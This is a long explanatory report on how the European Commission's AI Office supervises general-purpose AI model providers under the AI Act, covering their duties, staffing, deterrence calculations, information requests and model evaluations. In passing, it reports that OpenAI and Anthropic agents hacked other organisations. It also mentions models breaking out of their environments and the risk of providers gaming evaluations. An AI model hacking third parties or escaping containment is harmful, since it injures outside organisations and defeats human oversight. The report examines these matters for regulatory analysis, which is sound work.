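# Who monitors compliance with the rules for general-purpose AI models, and how enforcement works

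## The obligations and the bodies that enforce them

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The best-known kind is the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) places legal duties on companies that bring general-purpose models to the European market. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to investigate and fine these companies.

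Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a company follows these rules. Anyone can check that it has published a required document, but mostly only people inside the company know whether its engineers ran the safety tests they should have, or protected the model's files against theft. The Commission therefore relies partly on its own inquiries and partly on information from company reports, expert advisers, national authorities, business customers, employees and outside testers.

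### The companies in the chain

The Act sets different duties for models and AI systems, and partly different authorities enforce them. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system that someone can use.

Suppose one company trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm builds a recruitment tool on that model, which reads CVs and ranks applicants. An employer buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the first company is the model's *provider* because it develops the model and places it on the market under its own name. It would still be the provider if it had hired someone else to develop the model, or if it gave the model away. The software firm is a *downstream provider*,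 meaning the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, in this case another company's. The employer is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in the course of its work.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) points out that one company can hold several of these roles. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model is both the model's provider and a downstream provider, because the legal definition of a downstream provider includes firms that integrate their own models.

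The recruitment tool also falls under the rules for high-risk AI, because the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. According to Teichmann, the software firm must therefore manage the tool's risks and put it through a conformity assessment, while the employer must ensure human oversight and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that amendments of July 2026 moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The model company's duties are separate and already in force.

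### Which models count

The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model doesn't set a numerical threshold, so the European Commission uses a rule of thumb based on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations) used to train the model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. However, a model above this threshold may be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough.

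A *systemic-risk model* is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model does not belong in the category, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its expert advisers.

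A firm that modifies someone else's model can itself become a model provider. Suppose the recruitment firm fine-tunes its model by training it further on data about past hiring. Under the European Commission's interpretation, the firm becomes a provider only if this extra training uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, the firm would have to use more than 10^25 operations. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers from the Commission dated March 2025, estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. Almost every firm that adapts a large model will therefore remain a downstream provider. A firm that exceeds the threshold need only document its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines behind this interpretation do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice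 of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. It is unsettled whether the model company would have duties under the Act if it sold only in the United States and the recruitment firm brought its finished tool to Europe. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) supports the view that it would, but practice has yet to confirm this.

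The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, but some duties apply during that period. A provider must notify the European Commission as soon as it knows a model will pass 10^25 operations, and must assess risks from the development of a systemic-risk model as well as from its use. The Commission expects to talk with these providers early in development, because they must reserve computing capacity in advance and so can tell how large the model will be before training ends.

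### What providers must do

Four duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models in general. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- draw up technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- supply information to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems, so that they understand what it can and cannot do and can meet their own legal duties;
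- put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting rights holders' reservations against the use of their works;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content on which it trained the model, following a template from the AI Office.

The first two duties require separate documents for different readers. The technical documentation describes the model's architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and the company keeps it until the AI Office asks for it. The company must give the second set to downstream providers without waiting for a request from the regulator. In the example, this set should tell the recruitment firm which tasks the model suits, which uses the model company forbids, and where the training data came from. Article 53 doesn't entitle the employer to these documents, and the employer depends on the instructions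 that come with the tool.

Providers must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before they place a model on the market.

Providers of systemic-risk models have four more duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity. Systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights,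 according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the recruitment tool discriminated against applicants in breach of those fundamental rights rules, that could count as a serious incident even though nobody was physically hurt.

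Providers of open-source models have lighter duties. They need not prepare either set of documents, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative, but they must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its parameters (the numbers that training produced), its architecture and information on its use. The European Commission adds that the provider may not monetise the model. These exemptions do not apply to systemic-risk models. Once anyone can download such a model, its developer can do little to restore safeguards that users remove, so the Commission notes that providers may have to assess and mitigate the risks before release.

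### Who enforces the duties

The member states and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act as a whole, an arrangement that *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, describes as hybrid. For general-purpose AI models, the Commission acts alone. Article 88 gives it "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the duties of model providers and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). The Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal standing. The lawmakers' stated reason for this arrangement was to make the best use of expertise at EU level (European Commission, *Recital 162*). The Commission's powers range from demanding documents to imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

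Other actors cannot penalise a model provider for breaching these duties, but several can supply evidence or ask the Commission to act:

- National authorities, which check AI systems on the market in each member state, may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when their own work requires it.
- The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, may send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning that the Office must assess and decide on.
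- Downstream providers may lodge a reasoned complaint against the company whose model they use.
- People who work with a provider may report suspected violations through the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool, anonymously if they wish.
- Members of the public may complain to the AI Office about the AI systems it supervises, though the Act gives them no explicit route for complaints about models.
- Independent experts may evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf if the Commission appoints them.

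In the recruitment example, the AI Office supervises the model company, and a national authority supervises the software firm and the employer. If the model company or another company in the same corporate group makes the tool, the AI Office generally supervises the tool as well, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. A national authority still supervises an unrelated employer.

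### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 use broad terms such as "adequate" cybersecurity and "sufficiently detailed" summaries. The July 2025 Code of Practice translates these into specific commitments. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and about a thousand stakeholders contributed. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission says most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

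A provider may use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. Relying on the Code does not give a provider a *presumption of conformity*, a term of EU product law meaning that the authorities must start by assuming that a company complies. A model provider gains that presumption only by meeting a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and only for the duties the standard covers. A company that stays outside the Code must use other adequate means to show that it complies, and the Commission assesses whether they suffice.

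For companies that sign the Code, the Commission focuses on whether they keep their commitments, and it may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

### When the duties apply

The duties of model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

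Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the recruitment firm built its tool on a model from the spring of 2025, it may have to wait until then for the documentation that buyers of newer models can already demand.

### Who can see a breach

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter of November 2026 in which The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others told EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' self-declarations. The signatories were campaigning for stricter enforcement, but the wording of the Act supports them on this point. Article 55 does not itself require providers to publish their test results or have an outsider check them. Anyone can at least partly verify whether a provider has met its duty to publish a training summary, but that duty concerns a document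 rather than the safety of the model.

Incident reporting falls in between, because the public may learn of an incident without knowing whether the company reported it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had heard about it from a company blog post.

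| Who can observe a breach | Duty | Models covered | What the observer can notice, and what stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Public summary of training content | All | A missing or very thin summary is plain to see. Its accuracy is not. |
| Rights holders, in part | Copyright policy | All | They may find signs that a company ignored their reservations. They cannot see how it applies its policy internally. |
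| Downstream providers | Information for firms that build on the model | All except open-source models without systemic risk | They notice documents that are missing, outdated or too vague to use. They cannot check the tests behind them. |
| Insiders, and the AI Office once it asks | Technical documentation for the authorities | All except open-source models without systemic risk | Nobody outside the company can tell whether the file exists until the AI Office requests it. |
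| Insiders, and outsiders with access to company records | Model evaluation and adversarial testing | Systemic-risk models | They can see that staff skipped or shortened a test. The released model does not reveal this. |
| Mostly insiders; outside testers in part | Risk assessment and mitigation | Systemic-risk models | Testers can show that a safeguard fails. Only insiders know which risks the company identified and left alone. |
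| Insiders and the AI Office | Reporting of serious incidents | Systemic-risk models | Victims or journalists may learn of the incident, but not whether a report reached the AI Office. |
| Insiders, and outsiders with access to the company's infrastructure | Cybersecurity | Systemic-risk models | Weak protection usually stays invisible to everyone else until someone exploits it. |

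## Supervising model providers with a small staff

Most evidence of a breach lies inside the companies, so the AI Office's staff have to request it, read it and judge whether it is complete. The two units that do most of this work together employed 71 people when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies by 1 September 2026. That is about two officials per company, and they also work on banned AI practices and the rules for AI systems.

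### How many people work on enforcement

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to over 140, mainly because they count different groups. The highest figure covers the whole Office, including people who promote AI research and innovation. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament around June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, put the total at more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

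The safety unit examines how risks from the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, are managed. If it has just over 40 of the 71 enforcement staff, about 30 remain for the other unit, which handles regulation and compliance. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. This is probably the safety unit under another name, counted on a different day or without some kinds of staff. In September, the New York Times again gave a figure of about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

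The Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Seven months later it had about 85, of whom some 30 worked on implementing the AI Act, wrote Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and long-standing critic of the Office's size, in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had apparently still not reached the resulting total of about 160 by June 2026.

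The AI Office plans to hire more staff, but they will arrive later than some reports imply. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants that stayed open until September, offers about 40 contract posts during 2027. The posts depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission may postpone or stop the recruitment. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) had reported on 31 July 2026 that the Office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies.

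These are probably the same posts, and the Commission first requested them for a different task. The Council of the EU published the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act with a financial statement in which the Commission requests 38 additional staff and the transfer of 15 existing ones. All 53 were to supervise AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own model and those inside very large online platforms. According to the statement, the existing workforce is sufficient only for the Office's existing tasks. The new tasks took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the additional staff had not yet arrived. Some of the recruits should still strengthen the supervision of models, because the job descriptions include evaluating general-purpose models and investigating breaches.

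Outside estimates of the staff needed are much higher. Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the nonprofit Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Voss wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, those units will have about 111 people. Both estimates were made before the Office had enforced the rules against any model provider, so there was no record of how long a case takes.

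### Why the Office struggles to hire

The Commission competes for staff with the companies it supervises. Transformer found AI Office vacancies with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay very little tax. Technical employees of leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. The Commission's rigid pay scales prevent it from offering much more to a candidate it particularly wants.

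Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The lead scientific adviser helps to evaluate models. Applications for the post closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant in autumn 2025. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford.

Applicants must be citizens of an EU country, which excludes most of the world's AI researchers. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that there are very few European specialists, and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Transformer also reports pressure to balance the nationalities of staff. In *Make a difference* (2026), a vacancy notice for a legal officer, the European Commission encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries but reserves no posts for them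 and promises to recruit on merit, so any such pressure is informal.

The new posts come with one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years at most. After that, a specialist who has spent years learning how a company tests its models will have to leave, unless the Commission finds them another kind of post. Still, the Office has attracted some well-qualified people, including early members of the safety unit who came from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute.

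That institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the usual comparison for the AI Office. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, according to figures Transformer took from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. These sums are start-up funding and are a poor guide to what either body spends today. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality and pay them more than ordinary civil servants. It also has no AI law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on research and testing, while the AI Office also needs lawyers and case handlers.

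A regulator's technical reputation can affect what a company shares with it voluntarily. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the EU in 2026, the Cambridge researcher Harry Law's interpretation was that the company might want only the best external testers. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with the British institute, in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The Commission can now demand access to a model instead of depending on goodwill, but it still needs staff who know how to use that access.

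### Patrols, alarms and sanctions

A regulator that can't inspect everything must decide where to look, how far to rely on tips, and when to punish. Three works from political science, economics and the study of regulation bear on these choices.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress creates rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that politicians have good reason to prefer fire alarms. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that bothers nobody and misses every violation outside its sample. With alarms, the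 people who complain do much of the searching at their own expense.

The argument for relying on complaints holds only in part for model providers, because someone has to notice a violation before reporting it. Customers can report missing documentation, but only an employee or an outsider with good access could report a skipped safety test. Complaints also tend to come after harm has occurred. That may be acceptable for a missing document, but the rules on systemic risk exist to prevent harm that would be very hard to undo. The AI Office therefore most needs to run its own checks on the duties that take the most resources to inspect.

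*Crime and Punishment* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker, treats breaking the law as a choice between costs and benefits. In the simplest version of his model, an offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. A government can therefore deter the same offences with frequent small fines or rare large ones. Rare large fines are cheaper, because raising the probability of punishment takes investigators and courts, while raising the fine costs the government very little. High maximum fines could therefore help an understaffed regulator, but they deter only companies that believe they might have to pay them. Becker also showed that offenders who enjoy taking risks respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity.

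*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, uses a pyramid to describe when a regulator should persuade and when it should punish. At the broad base, the regulator tries to persuade companies to comply. If a company refuses, the regulator moves up to warnings, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to revoking the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Constant punishment makes well-meaning companies defensive and takes up staff time, while persuasion alone allows dishonest companies to exploit the regulator. The possibility of severe sanctions makes persuasion more effective because both sides know what may follow.

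The Commission's approach resembles this pyramid. Christoph describes its powers as graduated, from requesting documents to evaluating a model to issuing orders that can take it off the market, all backed by fines. The AI Office expects to continue its technical dialogues with companies and to use formal powers when dialogue is insufficient, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary of the Office's answers to common questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative.

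A pyramid saves staff time because most cases should end near the base, but it works only if officials can tell when persuasion has failed. If a company gives friendly but incomplete answers and nobody at the Office has time to check them, the company stays at the base indefinitely.

### How likely must detection be?

Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and saves €20 million by skipping safety work that the AI Act requires. The Act limits fines for a company of this size to 3% of turnover, which here is €300 million. Suppose also that the provider cares only about money and weighs the saving against the expected fine.

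If the Commission always imposed the maximum, it would need to catch and fine only one breach in fifteen, because 6.7% of €300 million is €20 million. The required probability rises quickly as fines become smaller:

| Fine | Share of the maximum | Probability of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | 100% | 6.7% |
| €150 million | 50% | 13% |
| €60 million | 20% | 33% |
| €30 million | 10% | 67% |
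| €20 million | 6.7% | 100% |

A fine below €20 million would not deter this company even if the Commission caught every breach. The Commission has not yet fined a model provider, so companies must guess which row applies. Its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers some guidance. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against several major platforms early on, but none led to a fine in the first year.

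The calculation leaves out some costs and benefits. A company that gets caught will usually still have to do the work it skipped, and it may lose customers. But skipping safety work may let it release a model earlier, which in a close race could be worth far more than €20 million. If the benefit were €150 million, even the maximum fine would need a 50% chance of detection to deter the company.

The Office can detect more breaches without a matching increase in inspectors by adding sources of information. Suppose its own questions uncover 20% of breaches and employee reports uncover 30%. If the two are independent, both miss 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of breaches, so together they find 44%. The total is less than 50% because both uncover the same 6%. At 44%, a fine of about €45 million is enough to deter the provider, compared with about €67 million with employee reports alone.

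Independence is a strong assumption. If officials ask good questions only after an employee tells them what to ask, the Office's 20% falls entirely within the employees' 30%, and the combined rate stays at 30%. Sources raise the combined rate most when they see different things, as customers and engineers do.

Reports also take time to check, and some are mistaken or malicious. Suppose the companies commit ten breaches a year, and outside reports reveal 4.4 of them on average. The Office needs five days to check any report, but a genuine one spares investigators 60 days of searching. The net saving is 55 days per genuine report, or 242 days a year, which is slightly more than one official works in that time. Checking 48 unfounded complaints a year, fewer than one a week, would take up almost all the time saved.

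If the Office could check each report in one day instead of five, it would take about 260 unfounded complaints to cancel out the time saved. The European Commission seems aware that faster sorting matters, because its 2027 posts include operations specialists who would sort incoming messages and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines. Even a reporting channel that takes more time than it saves can be worthwhile if it reveals breaches that officials would never have found themselves.

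### Whom the Commission questions first

The first round of information requests combined a broad survey with a narrower inquiry. More than 30 AI companies received questions about copyright, including the public summaries of their training data, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by the news outlet Euractiv. Selected developers of the most advanced models also had to explain:

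- how they protect models and physical infrastructure against theft, whether by people or by other AI systems;
- what access they give to external evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

This fits the expectation in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) that the Office would begin with issues common to all providers, such as safety and security. It also saves staff time, because officials can write one set of questions for many companies, and the companies do the work of answering. Such a survey takes officials less effort than any other kind of monitoring, but it is weak because it collects only what each company chooses to write. Its value depends on whether officials compare the answers with each other and with outside evidence, then follow up on the gaps.

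Virkkunen said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. This avoids asking for the same information twice. It also means a company can postpone a formal request by talking to officials, and an informal conversation may leave a less detailed record than a formal written reply.

After the summer's hacking incidents, Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk, and called the Commission's working methods unsuited to such rapid developments.

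### Signatories and non-signatories

The Commission also distinguishes between companies that have signed the Code of Practice and those that have not. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, and Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed, according to Christoph. By mid-September 2025 the Code had 27 signatories. Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security in 2025. It therefore had to show by other means that it met the duties on transparency and copyright.

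In its guidelines, the Commission promises greater trust to companies that sign the Code. Other companies can expect more information requests and must explain their measures in more detail. The practical reason is that officials can use the Code as a checklist for a signatory's documents. When a company has devised its own approach, officials need more time because they must first understand it and then decide whether it is good enough.

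The Code is a reference point even for providers that have not signed it. Mätzler concludes from the first requests that the Office expects providers either to have signed or to comply with the content of the three chapters in another way. Providers that refuse to sign therefore avoid little of the Code's substance and face more questions.

Greater trust in signatories could, however, leave their breaches undetected. A company that intends to skimp on compliance has a reason to sign, because it will then face fewer questions. Since most leading developers have signed, the lighter supervision would apply to many of the models that could do the most damage.

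The Commission can reply that trusting signatories does not mean getting less information from them. Signatories of the safety chapter have promised to send the AI Office documents about their safety practices, so officials need to ask for less. Signing also did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from scrutiny after their models hacked other organisations during the summer. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents about these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

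This is good evidence that the Office will press a signatory once it knows something has gone wrong, but weaker evidence that it would discover a breach the signatory kept quiet, because both companies had disclosed the hacks publicly. Hidden breaches therefore remain a concern, particularly for duties such as model evaluation, where a company's documents may describe tests its staff never completed.

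In the earlier example, if trust lowered the chance of detecting a signatory's breach from 44% to 20%, the fine needed to deter it would rise from about €45 million to €100 million. The Office could offset part of this drop in detection by selecting some signatories at random for a full check. With 25 signatories and five checks a year, each company would face a 20% chance of inspection. If a check always uncovered a breach, the overall chance of detection would rise to 36%, and a fine of about €56 million would be enough. At 100 staff-days each, the five checks would occupy two or three officials full-time. A thorough evaluation of an advanced model could take far longer, and each one would occupy specialists from a safety unit of about 40 people.

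## The AI Office's powers, from information request to fine

Suppose the provider in the earlier calculation, with its worldwide turnover of €10 billion, has assured the AI Office that it thoroughly tested its newest systemic-risk model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it actually cut the tests short to release the model sooner. The Office suspects this. Before the Commission can fine the provider, it needs evidence and must let the provider reply. Its decision may also have to hold up in court if the provider challenges it.

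*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure for using the Commission's graduated powers. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers did. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can fine a company without first using every other power, so documents that plainly prove a breach could be enough.

### Monitoring and dialogue

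Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors whether providers comply with the Act and whether signatories keep to the Code of Practice. It does not need to suspect a breach to do this. In the example, the first sign of trouble could be a message from an employee, or an outside researcher's finding that the model is much better at hacking than the company's documents suggest.

Officials would normally start with an informal technical dialogue. The European Commission calls this "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Providers have a general duty to cooperate, but the specific fine for failing to answer a formal request does not apply to informal questions.

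Virkkunen told Euractiv in an interview (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had contacted developers that had not answered its informal questions about copyright or had not published the required summary of their training data.

In the example, an informal conversation could settle the matter with little effort if the company admitted the gap and completed the tests. But it would also warn the company, which could then quietly run the missing tests and present them as older work. Officials would need dated records to discover the deception.

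The Act also provides for an optional *structured dialogue*, which the AI Office can open before it requests access to a model or asks for changes. Christoph explains that officials can use it to learn about a company's internal testing, safeguards and risk mitigation. Unlike an ordinary meeting, an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period within which the Commission can impose a fine.

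### The information request

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs. It can also demand information for the Scientific Panel if the Panel's work requires it. In the example, officials might ask for the test plan, the dates and results of each test, and the names of the managers who approved the release.

The company must reply by the deadline the Commission sets. It can ask for an extension before then, and the Commission considers whether a delay would harm the investigation. The company sends its documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats like a handwritten one. The Commission treats a file as not received if it does not open, contains malware or has a signature the Commission cannot verify, but must tell the company and give it time to correct the problem.

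A formal request is useful even when officials expect a poor answer, because an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply is itself a breach and may be easier to prove than the breach under investigation. To show that a company broke its duty to test a model, the Commission has to establish what adequate testing would have involved, but an internal email with a different date may be enough to show that the company lied about when it ran a test.

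The Office still has to notice that something is missing from the company's reply. Competition inspectors can search a company's offices and copy its files, but the Commission's powers over models do not include this. If the company leaves out the shortened tests and no insider comes forward, the reply may look complete.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office titled its first requests, of 24 August 2026, "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act use the same term. Under those laws, the Commission can fine a company for answering a simple request with false information, but not for leaving it unanswered. To make an answer compulsory, it has to issue a formal decision.

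The AI Act does not appear to make this distinction. artificialintelligenceact.eu lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request among the grounds for a fine, without limiting it to a particular kind of request. Euractiv reports, however, that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a new one, after which the company risks a fine for failing to reply. A provider that ignored the August letter would probably receive another before any penalty, but the Act does not clearly entitle it to one.

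Virkkunen did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they were among the recipients. In October she told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

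The questions on security, external evaluators and monitoring of use correspond to duties that are hard to check from outside. Constantin reports that the security questions covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, as well as theft. The answer on containment could help officials assess both a company's cybersecurity and its plans for preventing loss of control.

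Mätzler adds that the questions on Article 55 went only to providers of systemic-risk models. He infers from the requests that the Office expects every provider to have checked whether its model counts as general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk, prepared its documentation, and, where necessary, appointed a representative in the EU.

The Commission could use public evidence to choose many of the more than 30 companies it asked about copyright. Euractiv had previously found that many developers had published only brief training summaries or none. The Star, carrying a report by the news agency AFP, instead gives "more than 30" as the total number of companies that received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, so it is unclear whether the 30-plus companies include the developers that received safety questions.

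The Commission has said little in public about the replies to the August requests. More is known about the separate requests it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October after their AI agents had hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both companies replied and that the Commission was still assessing their answers in early December. It cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

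Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. In their November open letter, The Future Society and others asked the Commission to follow the requests with evaluations and, if needed, fines and removal from the market. Four months is a short time to judge a new regulator, especially when the questions are technical. But companies don't yet know whether the Office will act on an unsatisfactory answer.

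### Evaluating the model

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, in two situations. It can evaluate any general-purpose model if the provider's documents are insufficient to establish whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risks the model poses at EU level, for instance after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.

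In the example, either reason could apply. The Commission would adopt a decision setting out the access it wants and the time limit. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission may also specify how quickly the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. Speed matters because some tests use very many prompts. A test with 100,000 prompts would take about a week at ten prompts a minute, but less than two hours at a thousand a minute.

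The regulation lists several kinds of access, which would help with different questions:

| Access | What evaluators could learn in the example |
|---|---|
| Application programming interface (API), through which other software uses the model | Whether an ordinary customer can get the model to help with an attack |
| Internal access | How capable the model is when staff run it without the filters that customers face |
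| Source code | How the company's safeguards and testing software work |
| Model weights, the parameters that training produced | Whether a little further training removes the model's safeguards |
| Hosting infrastructure | Whether the company protects the model against theft as it claims |
| The system's state during use, which evaluators may inspect and change | Whether hidden instructions or other settings alter the model's answers |

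The Commission may have access to everything the company's own employees can access, or more, as long as the access is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The company may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. Giving evaluators a more cautious version of the model than the one customers use would defeat the purpose of the test.

CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies, called these powers disproportionate in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), its response to the draft the Commission published in March. It wanted officials to use an API where possible and request deeper access only as a last resort, because leaked source code or weights could expose trade secrets.

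The Commission kept the full list and set no order of preference. This is reasonable for the most serious risks, because an API often shows only how a model behaves with its safeguards on, and a thief who stole the weights could remove them. A demand for weights would be hard to justify under the regulation's test of appropriateness if the question were simpler, such as whether the instructions for customers describe the model correctly.

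The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. If engineers could read the test prompts, they could work out what officials suspect, and they could train the model to answer those prompts safely without fixing the wider problem.

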